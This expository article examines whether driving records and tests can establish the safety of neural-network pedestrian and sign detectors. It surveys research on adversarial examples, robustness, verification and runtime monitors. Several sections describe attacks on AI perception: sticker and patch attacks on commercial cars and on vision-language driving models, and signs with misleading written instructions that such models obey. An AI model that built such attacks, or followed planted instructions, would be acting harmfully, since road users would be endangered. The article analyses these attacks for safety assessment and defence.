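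Out of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the best network mislabels about 6 when they are unaltered and another 18 after the search alters them. Networks trained in the ordinary way usually label almost none of the altered images correctly. The difference comes mainly from adversarial training, which alters each training image to mislead the network and then trains the network on the altered version. With ten search steps per image, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

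Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were about 8 percentage points less accurate on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A car processes unaltered images all day and may never encounter an attack, so raising its detector's robust accuracy this way could make the car more dangerous in ordinary traffic.

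100% is not the right target either. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10, a record at the time, and predicted from the trend that larger networks and more data would level off near 90%. A small group of people they tested on altered images also scored about 90%. The search had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. The best network is therefore about 15 points short of human performance, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that closing this gap by scale alone would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the most powerful chips then available.

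A network can also resist small changes without classifying images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images using four robust ImageNet classifiers. On each image, two of the classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". When 60 people chose between the two labels, each classifier matched their answers about half the time.

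This result is less damning than it sounds. Exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers can match each answer, so the design guarantees an average of 50%. A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images is more informative. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

### Defences that only beat weak tests

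Many early defences looked strong but failed under harder tests. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a search that follows it makes no progress. The network appears robust, but the harmful images still exist, and a tester can find them by searching without the gradient or working around the rounding.

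Other developers added a detector to reject altered images. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which Carlini and Wagner easily bypassed ten such detectors. A detector may recognise the altered images that its developer collected, but an attacker who knows about it can look for images that fool both the detector and the network.

The choice of test also affects the scores of good defences. One of Reznik and colleagues' four classifiers scored 46.5% under a 100-step gradient search and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The most robust of the four scored 63.9% and 62.3% on the same tests.

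Anyone judging a developer's figure for robust accuracy can ask for a few checks. Running the gradient search for more steps should hardly lower the figure, and a search without the gradient should not find failures that the gradient search missed. As the tester raises the limit on how much each input may change, robust accuracy should eventually fall to around zero, since a tester who can change the pixels freely can turn any picture into any other. If accuracy stays high, the search is broken. The tester should also have known how the defence works.

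### Fog, blur and unusual poses

Fog, a blurred lens, a tilted camera or a person lying in the road can also mislead a network, without anyone searching for the worst case. These usually change pixel values by far more than 8/255. Even thin fog can brighten a dark coat by more than that, and shifting an image sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object. High robust accuracy is therefore not direct evidence of how well a network performs in fog.

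Unlike random noise, a natural change such as fog alters thousands of neighbouring inputs in the same direction, so its effects need not cancel out as those of random noise do in the example above. The network that Schmidt and colleagues tested became less accurate in artificial fog.

The usual test applies such changes at several strengths to a set of labelled images and measures accuracy again. *ImageNet-C*, for example, contains photographs with added blur, noise and weather effects, while *ImageNet-R* contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used both, along with random noise, masks and altered objects, to test 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

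Training on ten times as many images reduced the rate at which the altered images fooled the models by only 3.2% on average. At that pace, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would reduce it by about 13%, roughly as much as making the model ten times larger. Some models trained on carefully selected images also did better than others trained on far more. These were general vision models, so the percentages don't carry over to the detectors used in cars. But the results give developers reason not to assume that ten times as many recorded miles will make a detector much more robust.

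Results from tests with natural changes, such as fog, can support a failure rate in the same way as staged scenarios, because a developer can measure how often fog occurs and combine that with the share of pedestrians the detector misses in it. Robust accuracy cannot be converted into a failure rate this way, because the test searches for the worst change regardless of how often it would occur.

A developer needs both kinds of test, because doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. In the study of 36 models, further training on adversarial images made one type of network better at handling changes in structure but not changes in colour.

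### From pixels to stickers

An attacker on the street has to put a physical object in front of the car, because they can't edit the camera's pixels. The object has to keep fooling the network as the distance, angle and light change. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues did this with stickers on a stop sign. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), their method could make a network read the sign as a speed limit. They knew the network's weights, which an attacker on the street would not. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

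Success rates in such studies depend heavily on test conditions. The physical test in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used signs printed on A4 paper, which are much smaller than real ones. A small print a few metres away fills as much of the image as a full-sized sign much further off, so the test distances don't correspond to distances on a road. Many studies also measure success on single frames, whereas a car takes many pictures of a sign as it approaches.

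### Four commercial cars on a car park roof

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. The tests used four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25-mile-per-hour speed limit signs, which made five combinations of car and sign.

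The researchers chose three attacks that aim to hide a sign from the car, including the 2018 sticker method. Each had already worked in the physical world on a network other than the one it was designed for. They rebuilt the attacks with help from the original researchers. The software in the cars is secret, so they designed a version of each attack on each of two publicly available networks. They ran each of the resulting 30 combinations three times. The cars drove towards the signs at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

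All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar networks. One of the two successful attacks used the original sticker method, which had a success rate of only 18.9% in its own paper. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

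Three runs per combination are too few to show that an attack doesn't work, because one that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time. The low overall rate is more reliable because it comes from 90 runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts every car from five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

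Wang and colleagues think this is partly because the cars remember signs. In a separate experiment, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it will hide the sign throughout the approach only 35% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results on this basis, some success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the network's weights.

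Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. The cars' networks may have differed too much from the public ones for the attacks to work.

Memory also makes a false sign more dangerous, because the car has to be fooled only once. If a false sign had a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of ten independent moments, it would succeed at least once 65% of the time. A later study involving two of the same researchers fits this reasoning. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced patterns that look to people like logos or graffiti but are read by networks as traffic signs. Two commercial systems accepted them as signs in 97% of runs. In simulation, the patterns caused unnecessary emergency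 stops every time.

The 6.7% is therefore not evidence that commercial cars are safe from such attacks. The figure applies to three older methods of hiding two kinds of sign. The tests on commercial cars also involved driver-assistance systems, which show signs to a human driver, so only the simulation measured how an automated car would react.

### Driving models that use language

Several research groups have built driving systems around vision-language models, partly because the models' broad training might help them handle rare situations. Two studies by the same group tested three of these systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in a driving simulator. In one scene, the car approached a pedestrian on a crossing next to a bus shelter. In the other, it drove along a motorway past a billboard, with a concrete barrier on its right. The researchers put an adversarial pattern in the advertising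 space and counted how often the model recommended the dangerous action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* that the three models gave the unsafe advice in 73.5% to 76% of frames under attack, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The errors typically lasted for six to eight consecutive frames, taken half a second apart, so a safety system that ignores brief errors would probably not have filtered them out.

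The patterns also carried over from one model to another. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), a pattern designed for one model was on average a little over 80% as effective against another model as against its own target. This differs sharply from the results on the car park roof. The patterns carried over best between two models with related image-processing components. The researchers suggest that the models share weaknesses because they process images in similar ways.

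The simulation also made the attacker's task easier, because no printer or real camera altered the pattern and the models used a single camera without radar or lidar. Even without an attack, the models recommended a dangerous action in about one frame out of every 16 to 26. Such models are far from ready to control a car, so these results are weak evidence about systems already carrying passengers. They do show that broad training on images and text has not by itself removed the problem.

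Written instructions can also mislead models that can read. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used signs with misleading instructions, which succeeded in up to 81.8% of attempts on a driving model called DriveLM and at least 87% on a small real vehicle. DriveLM did correctly ignore some simple signs and stop for pedestrians. Because the model reads the words correctly but wrongly follows them, these signs are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, and a test that measures only whether a network recognises what is in the image would miss the error.

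## Judging what adversarial examples prove

A car can drive 200 million miles without meeting an adversarial example, so it is not obvious why such images should count against its record. Jha and colleagues think they do, even if nobody ever attacks a car. Their argument has four steps:

1. For every image that a network labels correctly, there may be several that it labels wrongly only a few pixel changes away.
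2. A correct answer for one image is therefore no reason to trust the network with similar images.
3. An engineer who has tested a set of images, however large, therefore knows little about the untested ones.
4. The cause is that the network only applies "statistical correlation to patterns of pixels" and does not interpret the world as its designers intended.

They conclude that such networks will always fail too often for safety-critical use, and that adjusting them cannot fix this. The attacks in the previous section support the first step of the argument well. The other three steps depend on why the wrong answers are so close, and researchers disagree about that.

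### How few pixels it takes

As confirmation, Jha and colleagues cite *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019), a mathematical analysis of how many inputs an attacker has to change to get any chosen answer.

An attacker should be able to make a network with m classes produce chosen scores by changing about m + 1 pixels, however many layers the network has. For example, a network might read handwritten digits from 784-pixel images and give each of the ten digits a score. An attacker wants to change ten pixels in a picture of a 7 so that it gets the same ten scores as a picture of a 3. In most networks, the scores change linearly with the pixels until an artificial neuron switches on or off, and then a new linear stretch begins. Within each stretch, the attacker has ten equations with ten unknowns. The attacker solves them, changes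 the pixels until a neuron switches, then solves the new equations and continues. An eleventh pixel helps to get around places where this procedure would otherwise get stuck.

The researchers tried this on a small network that was 95.7% accurate. They found no solution with 10 pixels, but with 11 they could make the network classify a 7 as any other digit, using the same 11 pixels each time.

The analysis does not apply directly to photographs, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge, because it lets a pixel take any value, even one darker than black. It also limits how many pixels change but not by how much, so a person might well notice 11 drastic changes.

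The result is awkward for the fourth step because it depends on the number of classes and the straight stretches, and hardly at all on what the network has learned. A network that recognised digits by exactly the strokes people use would apparently have the same weakness. The analysis gives a reason to expect wrong answers close by, but it doesn't show that they come from a wrong way of recognising digits.

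### The link to errors in noise

Networks also make mistakes on images with random noise, which is not designed to mislead them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that these mistakes and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon.

For a linear classifier, the link is exact. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every input, and the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest wrongly labelled image is at distance

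d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 1% becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of an image with 3,072 inputs is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far.

Deep networks roughly matched this formula in most tests. For one photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". At that error rate, the formula predicts an adversarial poodle at a distance of 0.25, and a search found one at 0.19. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect from how often networks fail in noise.

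But under the same formula, the distance to the nearest error depends only weakly on the failure rate. If engineers improved the linear classifier until it mislabelled only one noisy copy in a billion, that distance would grow from 0.23 to 0.60. A change of 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 inputs alters each by less than 3 brightness levels out of 255, which hardly anyone would notice. A classifier could therefore be very reliable in noise and still have an adversarial example close to every image.

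Ford and colleagues also found a case that supports the second step without any attacker. A network trained on noisy images correctly labelled 57% of photographs with heavy noise, but only 10% of such photographs saved as compressed files, which look almost the same to a person. Across five strengths of noise, compression lowered the network's average accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3%, but an ordinary network's only from 40.3% to 36.6%. The extra training had apparently taught the network to cope with one exact kind of noise, and compression removed most of the benefit.

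In the same study, adversarial training made a network worse at handling changes in contrast. With the most severe change, it was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

### Where the wrong answers lie

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so natural images make up a tiny part of all possible images. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, picture the natural images as a thin sheet floating in a large room. During training, the network is scored only on images in the sheet. They propose that the boundary between two labels, such as "cat" and "guacamole", first moves very close to the whole sheet and then develops shallow dents, so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamoles. An attacker can therefore get a cat labeled "guacamole" by moving the image a tiny step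 straight off the sheet, rather than along the sheet to a real picture of guacamole.

To test this, they approximated the sheet with a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They then split each adversarial change into a part along the sheet and a part leading away from it. The part leading away looked like noise and was almost enough by itself to change the label. The part along the sheet barely affected the classifier's scores, but it made sense to people. In a change meant to turn an 8 into a 2, for example, this part began to open the loops of the 8.

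If this explanation is right, a car's cameras should rarely record anything like an adversarial example. But sensor noise, dirt and compression also push images off the sheet, and the compressed photographs show that such changes sometimes matter.

### What a random sample can show

A random sample of encounters can measure how often a detector fails, even if the detector gets one image right and a nearly identical one wrong. Suppose a developer draws 3 million encounters with pedestrians at random from actual use, and the detector misses nobody. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a million. This calculation does not assume that the detector treats similar images alike, just as a pollster who questions randomly chosen voters does not need to assume that neighbours vote alike.

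The failure rate is the sum of P(x) over all the inputs x that the network gets wrong, where P(x) is the probability of x in actual use. There may be countless adversarial examples, but together they add almost nothing to this sum. In the previous section's linear example, random noise practically never had even half the effect of the worst change. Even if a laboratory found an adversarial version of every image in a test set, that would be no reason to raise the estimated failure rate.

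This defeats the third step as it stands. A random sample cannot show that the network will be right about a particular untested image, but a safety claim concerns the share of images it gets wrong. It also doesn't follow that networks will always fail too often, because the images they get wrong can be very close to ones they get right and still be very rare in use.

Jha and colleagues also point out that safety-critical systems often fail in cases that differ abruptly from their neighbours. Conventional software does too. A program may handle an altitude of 32,767 feet and fail at 32,768 because the number no longer fits into the space reserved for it. Engineers who tested such programs statistically never had to assume that neighbouring inputs behave alike. But a reviewer could also find the limit by reading the code, whereas no reviewer can find the corresponding limits in a network's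 weights.

### When conditions change

Like a record of miles, the estimate holds only for the conditions from which the sample came.

Suppose the 3 million encounters took place in Phoenix, and the fleet moves to a city where some kinds of encounter are up to ten times as common. The developer can allow for this without assuming anything about similar images, because the rate of misses can be at most ten times as high. The upper limit therefore rises from one to ten in a million.

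Suppose that 1% of encounters in the new city are of a kind that never occurs in Phoenix, such as pedestrians in heavy snow. The Phoenix sample puts no limit on how many of these pedestrians the detector misses. If it missed them all, the overall miss rate would be at least 10,000 in a million.

Few engineers would expect that, because people in snow still look like people. Their reasoning assumes that the network gives similar answers to images that people find similar, which Jha and colleagues call an assumption of smoothness. Anyone who applies a driving record to a new city or a retrained network relies on some version of this assumption. A developer also relies on it when they test a staged crossing at 20 and 30 metres and assume that the detector works at 25.

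Adversarial examples undermine this assumption because they show that a network can label two images differently even when they look identical to a person. The second step is therefore sound as a warning against judging by eye which new conditions a test record covers.

It is less clear how badly the assumption fails in practice, because natural conditions such as snow, unlike adversarial examples, are not designed to mislead a detector. Classifiers lost accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test but still labelled most of the images correctly, and Waymo's injury record is good in several cities. Networks evidently do extend what they have learned to new conditions, but developers have to test them in those conditions to find out how far.

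A random sample of past driving can't predict how often deliberately misleading signs will appear, because that depends on what people decide to do. A fleet could drive 300 million miles without meeting one, and somebody could put up a hundred the following week.

### Features that people do not use

The fourth step concerns what a network has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) agree in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks use patterns that mean nothing to people, but argue that these patterns are real properties of the images and help predict the right label.

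They define a feature as any number that one can calculate from an image, such as how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that f tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

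average of [min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. An attacker can then change the network's answer by reversing the features that are useful but not robust.

To show that such features exist, the researchers altered each image slightly until an ordinary network mislabelled it, for example by labelling a dog as a cat. They put the altered images into a new training set with these labels, nearly all of which a person would consider wrong. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

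| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, with target labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, with one fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising because everything that looked like a dog in that training set had the same wrong label. A network that learned from what people see would therefore have got almost every test image wrong. The tiny alterations seem to have contained information that also helps with ordinary photographs.

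In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by a robust network remained informative. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. This suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not just the training method.

The dimpled-manifold model of Shamir and colleagues explains the mislabelled training set differently. The altered images lie just across the first network's boundary. To give them their new labels, the second network has to put its boundary in nearly the same place, so it labels ordinary photographs much as the first one did. Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible. Ilyas and colleagues also concede that adversarial examples can have other causes, because Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit any useful feature.

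*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* weakens one part of the fourth step and strengthens another. If its account is right, the correlations that Jha and colleagues dismiss help explain why a detector does well on millions of new images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, also concludes that these correlations are more than accidents of one training set.

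But a developer can then hardly claim that the detector recognises pedestrians the way its designers intended. A detector might rely partly on a faint texture that one camera model leaves around the edges of clothing. It could work well for 100 million miles and get worse as soon as the manufacturer changed the camera's software.

A newer theory could make adversarial examples weaker evidence about what a network has learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. Small changes to many inputs might then disturb the score for "pedestrian" through unrelated features that share its neurons, even if the network had learned the right features for recognising people. While such an explanation remains possible, the fourth step needs support from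 other kinds of failure.

### Shortcuts and equal test scores

Mistakes on ordinary images provide better evidence than adversarial examples do. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues gathered many examples of shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. Networks that recognise cows in a meadow can miss cows on a beach, because grass was a good sign of a cow in the training photographs. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to tell which hospital an image came from, and it did worse at unfamiliar hospitals.

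A camera could easily record a cow on a beach, so a shortcut of this kind adds to the failure rate. It also shows that the network does not do what its designers intended. The early detector that had trouble with yellow clothing may have learned a similar shortcut. Searching for adversarial examples is a poor way to find shortcuts, since a network that relies on a green background could be very hard to fool with small changes to the image.

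A good test score also doesn't show which rule a network has learned. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained dozens of copies of an image classifier that differed only in random choices made during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on the usual test set, but their scores varied much more on some altered images, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found a similar problem in networks that detect eye disease when the images came from a type of camera missing from the training data. They called the problem underspecification because many different networks can fit the same training data and get the same test score.

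This is another reason for caution in crediting a retrained detector with its predecessor's miles, even if both versions get the same test score.

Developers can check for underspecification with little extra work by training several copies of the model and running them all on the same recorded drives. Where the copies' outputs differ, the training data did not determine the answer, and an engineer should review the scene. Agreement is less informative, since all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

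### People are slightly vulnerable too

Sensitivity to tiny changes does not prove that a network isn't really recognising objects, because such changes can also mislead people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to mislead several networks at once and showed the results to people for less than a tenth of a second. People chose the wrong one of two labels more often than for the unaltered photographs.

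Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in 2023. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

People can also often tell how a network will respond to an adversarial image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people picked the label a computer was most likely to give. For most of the images, they chose correctly at rates well above chance. Some of the patterns networks use are therefore not completely foreign to human vision.

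Adversarial changes affect people much less than they affect networks, which may give the wrong label with near certainty. Someone who finds one picture slightly more cat-like than another can still see what is in both. But the comparison favours people, because the researchers used the networks' weights to find the most damaging changes, and nobody can run that search on a human brain. The experiments show that some vulnerability is compatible with seeing well enough to drive, but not how much is acceptable.

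### Lowering the prior instead of raising the failure count

In slides from 2022, Jha and colleagues list both adversarial examples and the long tail of failures found in road tests as evidence that perception is unpredictable. An assessor should use the two differently. A failure on the road adds to the count used to estimate a failure rate. A single adversarial example is enough to refute any claim that the detector finds every pedestrian a person would see. It is also some evidence, though weaker, that the network has not learned to recognise pedestrians as its designers intended.

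Eliminating a detector's adversarial examples would not establish that it perceives accurately. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that robustness is "not the topic we really care about", because they want assurance of accurate perception. For example, a detector could be perfectly robust and still consistently miss people in wheelchairs.

In conservative Bayesian inference, this evidence bears on θ, the prior confidence that the car is, for example, a hundred times safer than a human driver. Suppose a developer claims a θ of 0.9, partly because it believes the detector recognises pedestrians as intended. After seeing adversarial examples, shortcuts and disagreements between retrained copies, the assessor might accept only 0.7. That change alone would raise the distance the car must drive without a death from 69 million to 194 million miles.

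How far the assessor should lower θ depends on what the developer based it on, and no formula determines the amount. If most of the confidence came from an emergency braking system that does not use the network, the assessor would have much less reason to lower θ.

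## Supporting the claim by proof, monitors and redundant sensors

An assessor who has lowered θ because of adversarial examples and shortcuts can raise it if the developer offers other evidence. The developer can prove properties of the network, add a component that catches its mistakes, or give the car a second way to perceive the street. The developer can also limit where the car drives and watch for early signs of trouble once it is in service. Most of these measures improve the car's actions more than its perception.

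### Proving a property of a network

A test runs a network on one input at a time, while a proof covers every input in a range. Take a single artificial neuron that receives two inputs, a and b, and calculates

y = max(0, 2a − b)

Suppose a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The output y is smallest when a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is largest when a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, which gives 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the neuron signals a pedestrian whenever y is above 0.4, it will signal one for all of the infinitely many permitted combinations of a and b.

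A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, carries the bounds from layer to layer, but they soon become too loose. Suppose y lies between 0.5 and 1.1, two neurons in the next layer both copy it, and an output neuron subtracts one copy from the other and adds 0.5. The output is always 0.5. But a verifier that treats the copies as unrelated must include cases where one is 0.5 and the other is 1.1, so it can only place the output between −0.1 and 1.1. It then fails to prove that the output is above 0.4.

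Cutting the range of y into eight equal pieces solves the problem. Within each piece the copies can differ by at most 0.075, so the output must be at least 0.425. But an image has thousands of inputs, and cutting up the range of each one would create far too many pieces. Modern verifiers instead track how neurons depend on one another, and split the problem according to whether a neuron is on or off. A network with 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ possible on-off combinations, but good bounds determine the state of most neurons in advance.

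### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property, and the verifier has to prove the property or find an input that violates it within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on five groups of problems.

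| Networks | Property | Proven | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | Advice follows stated rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million weights | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | Changes of up to 1/255 don't change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
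| Traffic-sign recognisers | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification works best on the collision-avoidance networks. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write rules for whole ranges of situations, such as what to advise when another aircraft is far away. Some of these verification problems originally took days to solve. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

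VGG-16 shows that a network's size alone no longer rules out a proof, but the VGG-16 group contained only 18 problems, and some of them changed a single pixel. The object detector's images measure 52 by 52 pixels, while a high-definition camera frame contains about 770 times as many values. The traffic-sign networks, which restrict most weights to 1 or −1 to save memory and power, did badly because harmful changes existed in at least 36 of the 45 cases.

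Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. For one group of problems, Kaulen trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to be easier to verify. One of them labelled 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier proved 35.5% of the test images safe from any change of up to 8/255. The most robust network on the public leaderboard labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and at most 75.3% of the test images are safe from such changes.

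Verifiers can have faults too. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the competition's winner. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so some of these proofs may be false, though it may also be better at this task. False proofs are hard to detect here because the designers of the transformer problems had removed images on which an attack succeeded. The winner gave one wrong answer, on problems with deliberately hidden violations. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that other software can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results.

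### Why nobody can prove that a detector finds pedestrians

The image problems in the competition mostly concern tiny changes to particular pictures. A second photograph of the same street, taken a metre further on, differs from the first by more than 8/255 at thousands of pixels, so a proof about the first photograph does not cover it. One group of problems allowed the camera to move, and the winner proved 93 of 100. But the permitted movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers in less than a microsecond.

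To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, a verifier would need the missing specification, a formula that is true of all images that contain a pedestrian and false of all others.

A second network can partly replace the formula. In another group of problems, a generator draws camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks the estimate for every image the generator can draw within a small range of settings. The winner proved 8 of these 21 problems and refuted 12. Such proofs are about situations rather than pixels, but they cover only the streets the generator draws, which may differ from real ones.

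For a perception network, a proof is therefore worth about as much as a perfect adversarial test and should raise θ very little. A proof is worth much more for software whose inputs are distances and speeds, including the software that checks the car's planned actions.

### Monitoring the car's actions

A monitor is a separate component that checks the main system while it runs and overrides it when it breaks a safety rule. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has published a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Jha and colleagues describe its principle as never being the cause of an accident, whatever other vehicles do. For a car that follows another, the rules give a minimum gap:

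d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ that of the car in front. The following car responds after a time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at B at most. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 15 metres. A monitor that finds a gap of 12 metres would make the following car slow down.

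Engineers can specify, review and even prove this calculation by conventional methods, but the result is only as accurate as the gap and speeds in the world model.

Some monitors can work with simpler information. A geofence compares the car's position with a map and stops the car from leaving an approved area. Emergency braking can respond to a radar reflection straight ahead without identifying the object. Jha and colleagues endorse independent monitors like these, with their own sensors, for checking that the car is inside its ODD and for intervening at the last second. A monitor without access to the car's plan can also do harm. For example, if the car moves over to give a cyclist more room, a simple lane-keeping monitor might steer it back towards the cyclist.

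A monitor needs a detailed world model to judge a plan several seconds ahead. If conventional software could build an accurate model, the developer could have used that software in the main system. An inaccurate model would cause false alarms. A separate neural network would raise the same assurance problem as the main one, and would probably receive less money and testing. Jha and colleagues therefore prefer that such a monitor share the main system's model, or at least most of its sensors and software, and that developers concentrate on keeping that model accurate.

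Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside. They accept that a guard for perception may itself have to use AI. In that case, it should differ from the main system and be demonstrably more reliable. The reliability condition is demanding, because a developer would have to show that the guard fails less often than the system it guards.

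An assessor can give an action monitor substantial credit for preventing bad plans, but the monitor deserves credit for preventing perception failures only to the extent that it has information about the street that does not come from the perception system.

### Predicting what the sensors will report

Most perception systems build a world model from sensor data. Jha and colleagues propose reversing this, so that the car uses its world model to predict each sensor's next reading and compares the prediction with the actual reading. A small error suggests that the model is right, and a large one counts as a "surprise" that needs an explanation.

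They compare the method to a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking moving objects. Suppose the model places a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and the camera, whose typical error is 1 metre, reports 30.6. The filter moves its estimate part of the way:

new estimate = 30 + K × (30.6 − 30), where K = 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

The result is 30.12 metres, closer to the model's prediction than to the camera's report because the prediction has the smaller uncertainty. The prediction and the report should typically differ by about √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.1 metres, so a difference of 0.6 metres is not unusual. A report of 36 metres, or of no pedestrian at all, would be unexpected.

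Comparing predicted with observed positions can also help the car choose a label. A bicycle usually moves along with the traffic and a pedestrian often crosses it, so the car can keep both labels in its model and favour the one that better predicts the next position. The car in Tempe instead discarded the victim's tracking history whenever its label for her changed.

When sensor readings conflict with the car's model of its surroundings, slower software with access to traffic rules and general knowledge decides how to respond. If one sensor conflicts with the rest, the car can ignore it briefly. If the sun is dazzling the cameras, the car can move into the shade of a truck. If many sensors conflict with the model, the car has to correct the model or rebuild it. On a motorway, for example, a camera may report a bicycle where the model predicted a van. Because bicycles are not allowed on motorways,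 the software can infer that the camera has probably picked out a picture painted on the van.

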